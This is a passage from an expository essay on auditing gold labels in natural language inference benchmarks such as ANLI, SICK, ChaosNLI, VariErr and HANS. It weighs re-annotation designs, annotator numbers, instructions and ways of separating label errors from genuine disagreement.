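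Expert readers found far fewer problems than these splits might suggest. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) had a linguist go through all 3,200 development items, which took several hundred hours. (Williams and Kiela had also worked on ANLI itself.) The linguist disagreed with the gold label on 2.6% of the items and thought that more than one label was appropriate for 5.0%. If the same is roughly true of the test set, the verifiers did remove most of the wrong labels. But the two problems moved in opposite directions over the rounds:

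| Expert's judgment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label wrong | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Several labels appropriate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 7.6% |

Stronger models may have pushed writers towards ambiguous items, but the third round also added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two, so the cause isn't clear.

One of the wrong labels shows the selection effect. The passage gives the judge Albert Levitt's dates as 1887 to 1968, and the hypothesis is that he died in the summer of 1978. The model correctly answered "contradiction", but the gold label is neutral, so the item passed verification as an example of something the model can't do.

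The 2.6% depends on which expert checks the labels. A second expert tagged 300 of the same items and flagged 17 as label errors, where the first had flagged 8. Their reported 93.6% agreement on this tag implies that they flagged only about three of the same items. Williams and colleagues think such differences arise mostly because one expert noticed a mistake that the other missed. If so, both may have missed many others. The usual way to estimate a total from two overlapping counts (8 × 17 / 3) gives about 45 errors, or 15%. This estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small, and it assumes that every flagged label was wrong, but it is a reason not to treat 2.6% as an upper limit.

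Some doubtful items are hard to notice because everyone who checked them agreed. In one ANLI item, the premise says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers chose "contradiction", since "some" normally suggests "not all". The model answered "entailment", which is right in strict logic because someone who gave all of the information did give some of it. ANLI's instructions describe a contradiction as "definitely incorrect", and it's at least debatable whether this hypothesis fits that description.

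A label that verifiers agreed on can also become wrong over time. Another premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". Both verifiers accepted the entailment label, and the writer explained that they were assuming the year was 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date should reject the hypothesis, and the test will count its answer as a mistake.

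### Items that are valid and hard

Items chosen to fool a model can still be good tests. In one item, the passage says that the cricketer John Barnard was born in 1794, died in 1878 and played from 1815 to 1830. The hypothesis is that he died before his fifth birthday. The model answered "neutral", which is clearly wrong. A set made up entirely of items like this would be both valid and difficult, and checking could make such a set possible.

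To show that most of a model's failures on a set are real, the set's builders need new labels for the finished items from people who took no part in selecting them. The original verifiers' votes can't be used for this, because they determined which items were kept. An item with a doubtful label may have passed because it happened to get two lenient verifiers, and a new group would be less likely to accept it. If the new annotators match the gold label far more often than the model does, most of the model's failures are probably real.

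An item isn't necessarily valid because several different models fail it, since good models should all fail a mislabeled item and tend to fail it in the same way. Williams and colleagues compared five later models on the development sets. The models' answers correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.65, but with the gold labels at only 0.36 to 0.47. The models may share weaknesses, or they may share some correct answers that differ from the gold labels. The correlations are consistent with either explanation.

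A stronger model's success is more informative when that model has not trained on the set. BERT scores 0% on the first round's test set because the set contains only items that fooled it. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets as BERT, SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6%, while random guessing would give 33%. If most of the gold labels were wrong, a better model should have matched few of them. This suggests that BERT was actually wrong on a good part of the set, but it is weak evidence about the items that RoBERTa also missed.

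The expert tags offer some further support. On the items tagged as label errors, the five later models gave the gold label an average probability of only 0.39 to 0.49, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 across the main types of inference, as one would expect if many of the tagged labels are wrong. But the best of the five models failed 37% of the development items, while the first expert flagged at most 7.6% as wrong or ambiguous. Even if that expert missed half of the flawed items, most of the model's failures would have other causes.

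Unlike most challenge sets, ANLI also includes the writer's explanation of each item the model got wrong, which often says why the target label was correct. A reviewer can check that explanation against the passage, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators checked each other's reasons. In one item, the passage is a news report about a motorcycle crash that mentions a lamppost. The writer's only argument for "The Lamppost was stationary" is that lampposts don't typically move. That is a good reason, and the model's answer of "neutral" looks like a real failure of common sense.

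## Collecting new labels: who, how many and under what instructions

Re-annotation means collecting new labels for existing items, independently of the gold label. The results depend a good deal on who labels the items, how many people label each one and what instructions they get, so the choice of design can determine whether a set looks sound or faulty.

### Experts or a crowd

SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) is an NLI corpus of 9,927 pairs made from simplified picture captions. Five crowd workers labeled each pair, with a short example of each label but no detailed guidelines. *Textual Inference* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) describes an early manual check of the corpus, which the team needed because they planned to test a new system on it. *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the corrections later expanded. Kalouli's team checked 1,513 pairs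 in which the first sentence supposedly entailed the second but not the other way round, and 1,651 pairs that differed in a single word and that a simple program could solve using WordNet. The two groups overlapped, so the team checked 3,016 distinct pairs in total. They changed the label of 409 of them, or 13.6%.

| Original label | Corrected label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 198 |
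| Neutral | Contradiction | 190 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 7 |

In a set like HANS, which merges neutral and contradiction, the 190 changes between those two labels would make no difference. That leaves 219 changes, or 7.3% of the checked pairs, and 205 of them go from entailment to non-entailment. So the experts were much stricter than the crowd about what counts as entailment. If the same is true for a challenge set, experts will tend to uphold the non-entailment labels on items where the heuristic fails, while ordinary readers will dispute more of them.

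The 13.6% can't be taken as the error rate for all of SICK, because Kalouli's team didn't pick the pairs at random. It may also be wrong for the pairs they checked. When two members of Hu's team went over the 409 changed labels, they gave the same label as Kalouli's team in only 246 cases (60%) and settled the rest by discussion. They didn't recheck the 2,607 pairs whose labels Kalouli's team had left unchanged, so they would have missed any errors there.

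The two teams later worked together on the whole corpus. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) counts roughly 100 problematic corrections, which may be what remained after the discussion. To save labor, the teams ran five rule-based inference programs on SICK and kept the original label wherever enough of the programs agreed with it. About 6,800 pairs kept their labels this way, and labeling the other 3,138 by hand took two years.

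This shortcut is a problem for someone auditing labels, because the old label helped decide which pairs a person would look at. The problem is most serious for the 4,274 pairs that the team accepted as neutral. Most of the programs output "neutral" whenever they can't find a proof, so all five could give that label to an entailment that depends on everyday knowledge. If the crowd had missed the entailment too, nobody checked it again.

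Well-trained crowd workers can produce labels that specialists accept. For *KLUE*, a collection of Korean language benchmarks, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers write new NLI pairs in Korean, following detailed guidelines. Four other workers then labeled each pair. Only 684 of 2,604 applicants passed the test for this labeling job. To check the result, Park and colleagues had four students of Korean linguistics who had not worked on the dataset label 100 of the finished pairs, along with 100 pairs from KorNLI, an older test set of machine-translated pairs with their original labels.

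| Students' answers | KorNLI | KLUE-NLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the gold label | 38% | 71% |
| Individual answers that match the gold label | 64.5% | 91% |
| Majority differs from the gold label | 26% | 0% |

(The zero may be slightly generous, since on two of the KLUE-NLI pairs only one student chose the gold label.)

The same four students labeled both samples, so carelessness or unusual strictness on their part can't explain the gap. Anyone who re-annotates a challenge set can use this design with little extra work by mixing in items from another set whose labels are known to be good. The 26% for KorNLI comes from only 100 pairs, though, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 18% to 36%.

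Yanaka and Mineshima (2022), in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, used both crowd workers and experts. A translator who didn't see the labels translated SICK into Japanese. They then collected new labels from six native speakers on a crowdsourcing platform and checked by hand whether each majority label made sense. The share of entailments fell from 28.8% to 22.0%, a net loss of 678 pairs.

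Translation changed some of the relations, so the loss of 678 entailments can't be read as 678 errors in the English labels. For example, English "mushrooms" means more than one mushroom, while the Japanese noun can mean one or several. According to Yanaka and Mineshima, such grammatical differences changed 242 labels to neutral. Even if all 242 pairs had been entailments before, they would explain only about a third of the loss. Faulty English labels and stricter annotators could both have contributed to the rest, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much each did.

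Who should re-annotate a challenge set depends on the objection to the label. If people may be misreading the sentence, as with the HANS template that leaves out a comma, a linguist's answer is worth more than a hurried worker's. The objection to "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" is that ordinary readers would trust the tourists, and a linguist who knows the intended label is poorly placed to judge whether they would. It makes sense to give linguists and ordinary readers the same items and report their answers separately.

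### How many people per item

Yanaka and Mineshima collected three labels per pair. All three annotators agreed on 70.1% of the pairs, only two agreed on 29.5%, and all three chose different labels on 48 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65.

Unanimous agreement among three annotators on 70.1% of pairs could reflect either occasional mistakes or real disagreement about the right label. If every pair has exactly one right answer but each annotator makes a mistake about 11% of the time, all three will agree on about 70% of pairs (0.89 to the power of 3). The rate will also be 70% if nobody makes a mistake but readers divide evenly between two labels on 40% of pairs, because three annotators will agree by chance on a quarter of those. Nearly all the labels are sound in the first case, but in the second a large part of the dataset has no single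 answer. Three labels per pair are too few to distinguish these cases, but 100 would be enough. The first case would give a split of roughly 89 to 11 on every pair, while the second would give about 50 to 50 on some pairs and 100 to 0 on the others.

Small groups also often return the wrong majority. Take an item with two possible labels, where 60% of all readers favor one of them. Five random annotators give the other label a majority when two or fewer of them side with the 60%:

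$$0.4^5 + 5(0.6)(0.4^4) + 10(0.6^2)(0.4^3) \approx 0.32$$

So about a third of such items will end up with the less popular label, even if every annotator reads carefully. With 100 annotators the favored label fails to win a majority only about 3% of the time, counting ties. The table gives this probability for other cases:

| Readers who favor the label | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 25 annotators | 100 annotators |
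|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 3% |
| 75% | 16% | 10% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Five annotators are enough for an item that nearly everyone reads the same way. When readers are almost evenly split, even 100 annotators may not settle which label is more common, but they will show that the split is close, which is usually more useful to know.

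*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), one of two studies that collected labels on this scale, took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers. Workers rated each pair on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

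They tested whether the disagreement was just noise around one shared opinion. For each pair they held out ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, which would be impossible with only five ratings per pair. One model assumed a single cluster of opinion, and the other allowed several. On most pairs the two models predicted the held-out ratings equally well, so one cluster was enough. Where they differed, the model with several clusters usually did better, which means that the held-out raters were divided in the same way as the others.

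The other study, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), kept the usual three labels, so its results are easier to compare with gold labels. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from the development sets of SNLI and MNLI. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". Three of the five original annotators chose entailment. The 100 new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so the original gold label was effectively decided by chance.

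Nie, Zhou and Bansal also checked how well the 100 labels replicate. They took 200 items each from SNLI and MNLI and collected 100 new labels per item from a separate group of workers. The two groups' majorities matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The original five-vote majorities matched the second group's on only 77.5% and 66%. A majority of 100 labels is therefore far more stable than a majority of five, but on these hard items it can still change with another 100 labels.

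A count of labels can exaggerate how many opinions it represents, because annotators tend to judge similar items the same way. The roughly 30,000 Japanese SICK labels came from six people, or about 5,000 each if they shared the work evenly, while ChaosNLI's SNLI labels came from 1,639 people. *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019) describes an annotation experiment on a small part of SICK, and *Curing the SICK* reports that annotators in such experiments often took opposing views but were each consistent. Someone who thinks "probably" is enough for entailment will label every "probably" item that way. If five people label 20 of these items, their 100 labels represent only about five opinions about the word.

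The best way to spend a limited labeling budget depends on the question. With a budget of 1,000 labels, collecting five for each of 200 items gives a good estimate of how often people agree with the gold labels on average, because chance differences in who labels each item largely cancel out across items. But it gives a poor count of how many gold labels most people would reject, because each item's majority rests on only five votes. Labeling fewer items many times each gives a better count.

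Collecting five labels for every item, and more only where the five disagree, saves a lot of money but misses some disputed items. Five annotators are unanimous about 9% of the time on an item that splits readers 60 to 40, and about 24% of the time on one that splits them 75 to 25. Collecting more labels for a random sample of the unanimous items would show how many disputed items were missed.

### Why ChaosNLI's rates don't apply to all of NLI

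The new majority label in ChaosNLI differs from the original gold label on 25.0% of its SNLI items and 31.8% of its MNLI items. People sometimes quote these figures as if they applied to the whole datasets. *Curing the SICK*, for instance, cites ChaosNLI as showing that 100 annotators would change the majority label on 30% of SNLI.

But Nie, Zhou and Bansal chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Such items make up about 15% of SNLI's development set and 16% of MNLI's, so the changed labels amount to 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, since a few items with four or five matching votes would change too, but they are far below 30%.

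The selection also explains why so many labels changed. For the earlier two-label item, with readers split 60 to 40, the chance of a three-to-two vote is proportional to $0.6^3 \times 0.4^2$ for the popular label and $0.6^2 \times 0.4^3$ for the unpopular one. The ratio is 60 to 40, so given a three-to-two vote, the probability that the unpopular label won is 40%. In general, this probability equals the share of readers on the minority side. If the minority share averaged 25% across the selected SNLI items, chance alone would produce a change rate of 25%, even if every annotator was careful.

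Chance in the original votes could explain even some of the large changes. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original votes were three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If only 7% of readers favor entailment, five random people would produce the original vote about 0.3% of the time. However, one of SNLI's five votes comes from the person who wrote the hypothesis, who had presumably set out to write an entailment here. Given that vote, the chance rises to about 2.5%. Quite a few such accidents will occur among 10,000 items, and a sample selected for three-to-two votes will include them.

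In a small pilot, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. These items still drew some disagreement, but much less than the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Their average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone gives the same answer, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the ChaosNLI items.

None of these rates carries over to a challenge set. HANS's short, artificial sentences might produce less disagreement than MNLI's phone conversations and fiction, or more if readers are divided about a construction that hundreds of items share. The only way to know is to label a sample of the challenge set.

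### What the instructions ask for

Kalouli and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly in *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*. They divided nine graduate students into three teams and gave every team the same 100 pairs from SICK and SNLI. The researchers considered half of the pairs clear-cut, such as a woman holding a boombox and a man holding a boombox. They considered the other half controversial, such as a man holding "a small animal" in one hand and a man holding "a big animal" in one hand, because people may differ about what counts as big. One team used SNLI's guidelines, another used improved guidelines that addressed known problems, such as deciding whether two sentences are about the same person or event, and the third got only a short definition of each label. The students also rated each pair's difficulty.

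| Guidelines | Agreement on clear-cut pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs | Average difficulty (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's | 72.1 | 51.9 | 2.14 |
| Improved | 76.7 | 52.5 | 1.95 |
| Definitions only | 50.8 | 38.9 | 1.5 |

The students with almost no guidelines found the task easiest and agreed with each other least. Presumably each settled on one interpretation without noticing that others were possible. So an annotator's confidence is poor evidence that the instructions were clear.

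Replacing SNLI's guidelines with the improved ones raised agreement on the controversial pairs by less than a point. The paper's stronger evidence for the improved guidelines comes from the pairs that each team rated as unusually difficult, where agreement was 35.3 with the improved guidelines and 20.6 with SNLI's. But the teams rated different pairs as difficult (14 for one team and 20 for the other), so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Each team also had only three students, so some of the differences may come from the students rather than the guidelines. The experiment is good evidence that having some guidelines is better than having almost none, but weak evidence that one set of guidelines is better than another.

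*Curing the SICK* reaches a similar conclusion after much more work. Kalouli and colleagues first labeled 345 pairs, discussed every pair on which anyone disagreed, and wrote guidelines covering 15 issues. They could settle some issues with a rule. For example, they agreed to treat "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" as a contradiction, on the assumption that both describe the same walker. They found no satisfactory rule for others, such as whether a woman who is cutting a tomato is slicing it. In strict logic the answer is neutral, since she might be cutting it into cubes, but most people would probably say yes. They eventually proposed recording the strict answer and the common-sense answer separately instead of choosing a single label.

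For a challenge set, the most important choice in the instructions is probably how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed, and a few words can decide it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote an early definition of the task, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader "would infer that h is most likely true". ChaosNLI's instructions describe entailment as "definitely correct". The labels for HANS's "probably" items depend on this difference, so a researcher could get nearly any verdict on them by choosing between the two wordings.

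The instructions should therefore follow the standard the model had to meet. If a model learned the task from MNLI, that is the fairly relaxed standard MNLI's annotators used, and agreement with the gold label among strict logicians doesn't show that the model made a mistake. If the model got a written prompt, annotators should get the same wording. Where the standard is in doubt, asking annotators for both the strict answer and the common-sense one adds little work and shows which labels depend on the standard.

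### Answers other than the three labels

ChaosNLI's workers had to choose one label even when they were uncertain. This keeps the data simple but makes the 50-to-50 vote on the parachute item hard to interpret. Half of the workers may have seen only one reading and half only the other, or all of them may have seen both and picked one at random. Letting annotators choose two labels, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases.

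Forced choice causes more serious trouble with ill-formed items. Park and colleagues report that the students often didn't understand one of the KorNLI sentences, or chose "neutral" because they couldn't work out how the two sentences were related. They chose "neutral" 56.75% of the time, although only 34% of the gold labels were neutral. On a test that merges "neutral" into "non-entailment", a confused annotator who chooses "neutral" on a heuristic-breaking item would be counted as agreeing with the gold label. A garbled item could therefore pass re-annotation with high agreement because nobody understood it.

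A separate option for items that don't make sense avoids this, as long as researchers keep those responses. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski offered such a checkbox but removed the responses before their analysis, which was reasonable for studying disagreement about meaning but would be wrong for an audit. *Curing the SICK* marked 71 pairs as ungrammatical and 41 as absurd and gave them no label, since each annotator might repair the sentence differently. However, it later counted all unlabeled pairs as neutral when testing models, so a model could lose points on an item that the experts had declined to label.

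### Keeping the old label out of sight

Annotators should choose their labels without seeing the existing ones, because it is easy to accept a proposed answer. None of these studies directly compares labeling with and without the existing labels shown, but a reader will probably think of cubes on seeing "neutral" next to the tomato pair and may not on seeing "entailment".

Screening annotators can also let the old label influence the new ones, but some screening is necessary. ChaosNLI's workers first had to answer five easy questions correctly, and 39.9% of the applicants for the NLI items failed. Those who passed then labeled 10 to 12 training items. About one in ten of the items after that was a hidden check, and ChaosNLI blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%. Even so, the remaining workers' accuracy on the easy items leveled off at around 92%. A handful of dissenting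 votes out of 100 is therefore not evidence that an item is ambiguous, since easy items attract about as many.

Whether screening is fair depends on the check items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal used items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed, so failing them is a fairly good sign of carelessness. Yanaka and Mineshima required annotators to match the researchers' labels on ten test questions, which is also a sensible way to teach a task but gives the researchers' reading more influence. If someone re-annotated HANS and used its gold labels for screening, a few check items containing "probably" or "unless" would exclude the people who read those words differently. The remaining annotators would then agree with the gold labels because of the screening.

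## Telling a wrong label from a real disagreement

Re-annotation often shows that people are split over an item, but not why. Error and ambiguity can produce nearly the same counts, as they do for two MNLI items with 100 labels each. In the first, the premise is that a speaker admits something is absurd and Sir James nods, and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of the annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. In the second, the premise is that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. Here 68 chose entailment, 27 neutral and 5 contradiction.

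*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) traces the two splits to different causes. In the first item, both popular answers are reasonable because a nod usually, but not always, means agreement. In the second, the premise describes how the words sound when the townsfolk say them, but not what the townsfolk think. Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that the words shared by the premise and hypothesis drew annotators towards entailment. If so, the majority label is wrong, and collecting another 100 labels would probably not change it. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know why the annotators chose their labels.

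### Explaining a label, then judging the explanation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to collect those reasons and test them. Their four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. The 500 items are a random sample of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI, so all of them had already split an earlier group of five annotators. The procedure has three steps:

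1. Each annotator gives every item one or more labels and writes a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month after finishing, each annotator sees all the explanations for an item, without names and with their own among them, and judges whether each one makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. If even one of them does, the label stays.

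In the second step, annotators judge whether each reason supports its label, so the same annotator can accept reasons for two different labels. This leaves room for ambiguity, unlike a discussion that has to end in a single label.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece, because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

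| Label | Written by | Explanation, in short | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | $5 for a piece of newspaper | Nobody |
| Neutral | Annotator 1 | The premise gives a low price, not a high one | All four |
| Neutral | Annotator 3 | The premise doesn't give a maximum | All four |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Annotators 3 and 4 |

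Annotators 2 and 4 rejected their own explanations, so the entailment and contradiction labels are errors and only neutral remains. Annotator 2 seems right to have reconsidered, since a price that can be as low as 5 cents can also be higher. But two of the three annotators who hadn't written the contradiction explanation accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the label.

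The same procedure could help with disputed items in HANS. Suppose two annotators say that "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" entails "The lawyer saw the banker". One explains that tourists have little reason to lie about this, and the other explains that the premise states that the lawyer saw the banker. The first annotator has a defensible reading of the task, while the second has overlooked "the tourists said", a difference that a count of labels would not show.

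### What the error counts mean

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report the results under two rules. Self-validation keeps an explanation if its writer still accepts it, and peer validation keeps it if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. The table counts each label once per item, however many annotators gave it:

| | Before validation | After self-validation | After peer validation |
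|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 177 |
| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 335 |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 130 |
| Total item-label pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Under the self-validation rule, 129 of the 878 item-label pairs (14.7%) are errors. These pairs include every label that any of four people gave to items already known to be difficult, so 14.7% is not an error rate for gold labels.

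Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, or 37.6%. This figure probably counts items where at least one annotator rejected one of their own explanations. It can't count items with a wrong label, because there were only 129 wrong labels. Annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations, but many of the labels were still considered valid because another explanation supported them.

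A later analysis, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), allows a correction to the figure. It examined 498 of the items and found at least one wrong label on 117 of the 333 that had received more than one label. There are 129 wrong labels in total, so between 117 and 129 items have a wrong label, or about a quarter of the dataset.

The rise in agreement after peer validation is limited evidence that the removed labels were wrong. Peer validation removes the labels that most colleagues reject, so agreement on the remaining ones will almost inevitably rise, whether or not the removed labels were wrong. The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is more informative, because the writers alone decided which labels to remove.

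Annotators were much less willing to take back "neutral" than the other labels. Of the neutral labels, 6% failed self-validation, compared with 20% of the entailments and 25% of the contradictions. Neutral may have been right more often, but it's also easy to defend, because the premise nearly always leaves something out. Peers rejected 118 explanations for neutral, and the writers stood by 92 of them. Self-validation might therefore uphold too many of the non-entailment answers on the heuristic-breaking items in HANS.

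### How far to trust second thoughts

The annotators judged their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so some may have changed their minds because of what they read. In one item, the premise is that students of human misery can savor its sadness, and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 first chose neutral because it wasn't clear that the students would be delighted. In the second round, annotator 1 rejected this explanation and accepted annotator 2's argument that "can savor" implies "will be delighted".

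This could be a real correction, or annotator 1 could have given in to a confident argument. Hiding the names makes it harder to defer to a particular colleague, but it doesn't make the arguments less persuasive. A simple improvement would be to have annotators judge their own explanations before seeing the others, and again afterward. The difference between the two rounds would show how much the other explanations influence them.

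Self-validation also can't catch a mistake that an annotator repeats. Someone who misreads the HANS premise "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" may well misread it again a month later. For items like this, other annotators' judgments are more useful than the original annotator's own.

A bigger problem is that the rule is more likely to count a label as an error when fewer annotators chose it. Writers rejected 11.4% of their own explanations overall. If these rejections were random, a label with one supporter would count as an error 11.4% of the time, and a label with two supporters only 1.3% of the time. Some valid minority readings may therefore count as errors because only one annotator supported them.

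Four annotators will often miss a minority reading. If 10% of careful readers favor a label, there's a 66% chance that none of the four will choose it. When the label does appear, it has only one supporter about 85% of the time.

### A statistical model of the same judgments

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed VariErr with methods from survey research and psychological testing. Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, they estimated how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. Their main model predicts whether judge $k$ accepts an explanation that annotator $i$ wrote for item $j$:

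$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + w_i + s_k + q_j + r_{ik}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the baseline, $w_i$ is how acceptable the writer's explanations usually are, $s_k$ is how lenient the judge is, $q_j$ is how easy the item is, and $r_{ik}$ is any extra tendency of this judge to accept this writer's explanations. The standard deviations show how much each part matters:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
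|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 |
| Item | 0.97 |
| Particular pair of writer and judge | 0.48 |
| Writer | 0.13 |

When everything else is average, a judge of average strictness accepts about 91% of explanations. A judge one standard deviation stricter accepts 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient accepts 97%.

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits several individual truths better than a single shared one. The differences between judges don't really support this, because a judge can reject more explanations by being stricter, without reading the sentences differently. The pair effect is better evidence, since it could mean that some annotators understand each other's readings. But the 16 pairs include four in which annotators judge their own explanations, so part of the effect may be that people are more lenient with themselves. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators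 might agree because they share a heuristic, such as giving too much weight to shared words.

A second model, more useful for an audit, predicts whether annotators reject their own explanations, which is VariErr's test for an error. The standard deviation is 1.19 between annotators but only 0.05 between items. The typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation to either side reject about 2% and 21%. These figures are rough because they come from four people, but they suggest that whether VariErr counts a label as an error depends a lot on how self-critical the annotator is.

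Chew and colleagues also tried defining the true label as the one whose explanations received the most acceptances. On the item about human misery, the one explanation for entailment and the two for neutral each received acceptances from two annotators. Neutral therefore wins by four acceptances to two, only because two people wrote an explanation for it. This definition makes entailment an error, but VariErr keeps the label because annotator 2 still accepts its explanation. The two methods disagree most about minority readings, which an audit needs to get right.

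### What people disagree about

Jiang and de Marneffe looked for causes of disagreement in the sentences. They took 450 MNLI items with 100 labels each, added 60 on which MNLI's original annotators had reached no majority, and sorted all 510 into ten categories. The table covers the 450 items, some of which belong to more than one category. Its last column gives the share of items on which at least 80 of the 100 annotators still agreed.

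| Category | What readers may disagree about | Items | At least 80 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic enrichment | Whether something likely counts as entailed, as with Sir James's nod | 165 | 13% |
| Lexical | What a word covers, such as whether "technological advances" includes electronics | 124 | 18% |
| Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same person or event | 75 | 15% |
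| Accommodating added content | Whether to ignore a small addition such as "said the report" | 51 | 25% |
| Implicature | Whether "some" suggests "not all" | 24 | 13% |
| Imperfection | What a fragment or a sentence with a typo means | 22 | 23% |
| Interrogative hypothesis | How to label a question | 15 | 20% |
| Presupposition | Whether "What changed?" implies that something changed | 12 | 0% |
| Temporal reference | Which moment the hypothesis is about | 12 | 25% |
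| High overlap | Whether shared words are enough for entailment | 8 | 0% |

Most of these causes don't point to careless annotators. The biggest category is about how likely a hypothesis must be, which clearer instructions could partly settle. The instructions also leave gaps on coreference and temporal reference, while questions and garbled sentences are problems with the items. A possible cause of disagreement doesn't always produce it. For example, 97 of 100 annotators ignored "said the report" and chose entailment.

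The smallest category is the most relevant to HANS. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that MNLI's high-overlap items may so often have the label "entailment" partly because annotators used the overlap shortcut themselves. If so, some people who answer "entailment" on a heuristic-breaking item may be making the same mistake as the model, and their votes shouldn't count in favor of its answer. But the category has only eight items, and the researchers had to guess what the annotators were thinking.

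Annotators' written explanations make it easier to tell a wrong label from a real disagreement. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI, a smaller dataset of 122 MNLI items, into eight types of reasoning. In one item, the premise is that an author starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI annotator answered "neutral" because the premise doesn't say whether they were realistic. Another answered "contradiction", explaining that the premise doesn't say they were unrealistic.

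Hong and colleagues present this as similar reasoning leading to different labels. It looks more like a wrong label, because missing information is a reason to choose "neutral", not "contradiction". HANS merges those two labels into "non-entailment", so the choice between them would make no difference there.

Annotators also have stable habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 16%. A small panel with several annotators like the first will accept more entailments that the premise doesn't state.

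Hong and colleagues found that annotators who use the same type of reasoning usually choose the same label, while annotators who choose the same label more often reason differently. They take this as a sign that reasoning is the main source of variation. However, some of their reasoning types nearly determine the label. "Absence of mention", for example, goes mostly with "neutral", so annotators who share it will tend to agree.

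### Can difficult grammar predict disagreement?

If words like "not" or "every" predicted which items people will dispute, that would save a lot of work. There's some reason to expect this, because such words change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark". Choi tested the idea on 3,113 ChaosNLI items, using a program to detect negation, quantifiers such as "most", and other words that affect the direction of inference.

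These features explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. When Choi used them to predict which items had above-median disagreement, the score was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among VariErr items with several labels, 40% of those with one of these words in the hypothesis had at least one wrong label, compared with 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

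This is good evidence that searching for logical words can't replace collecting labels. It is weaker evidence about HANS, because ChaosNLI contains only items that had already caused disagreement, which makes differences between items harder to detect. Choi's program also doesn't search for conditionals or the word "probably", so the results don't cover the HANS templates that use "if", "unless" or "probably".

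### The argument over "neutral"

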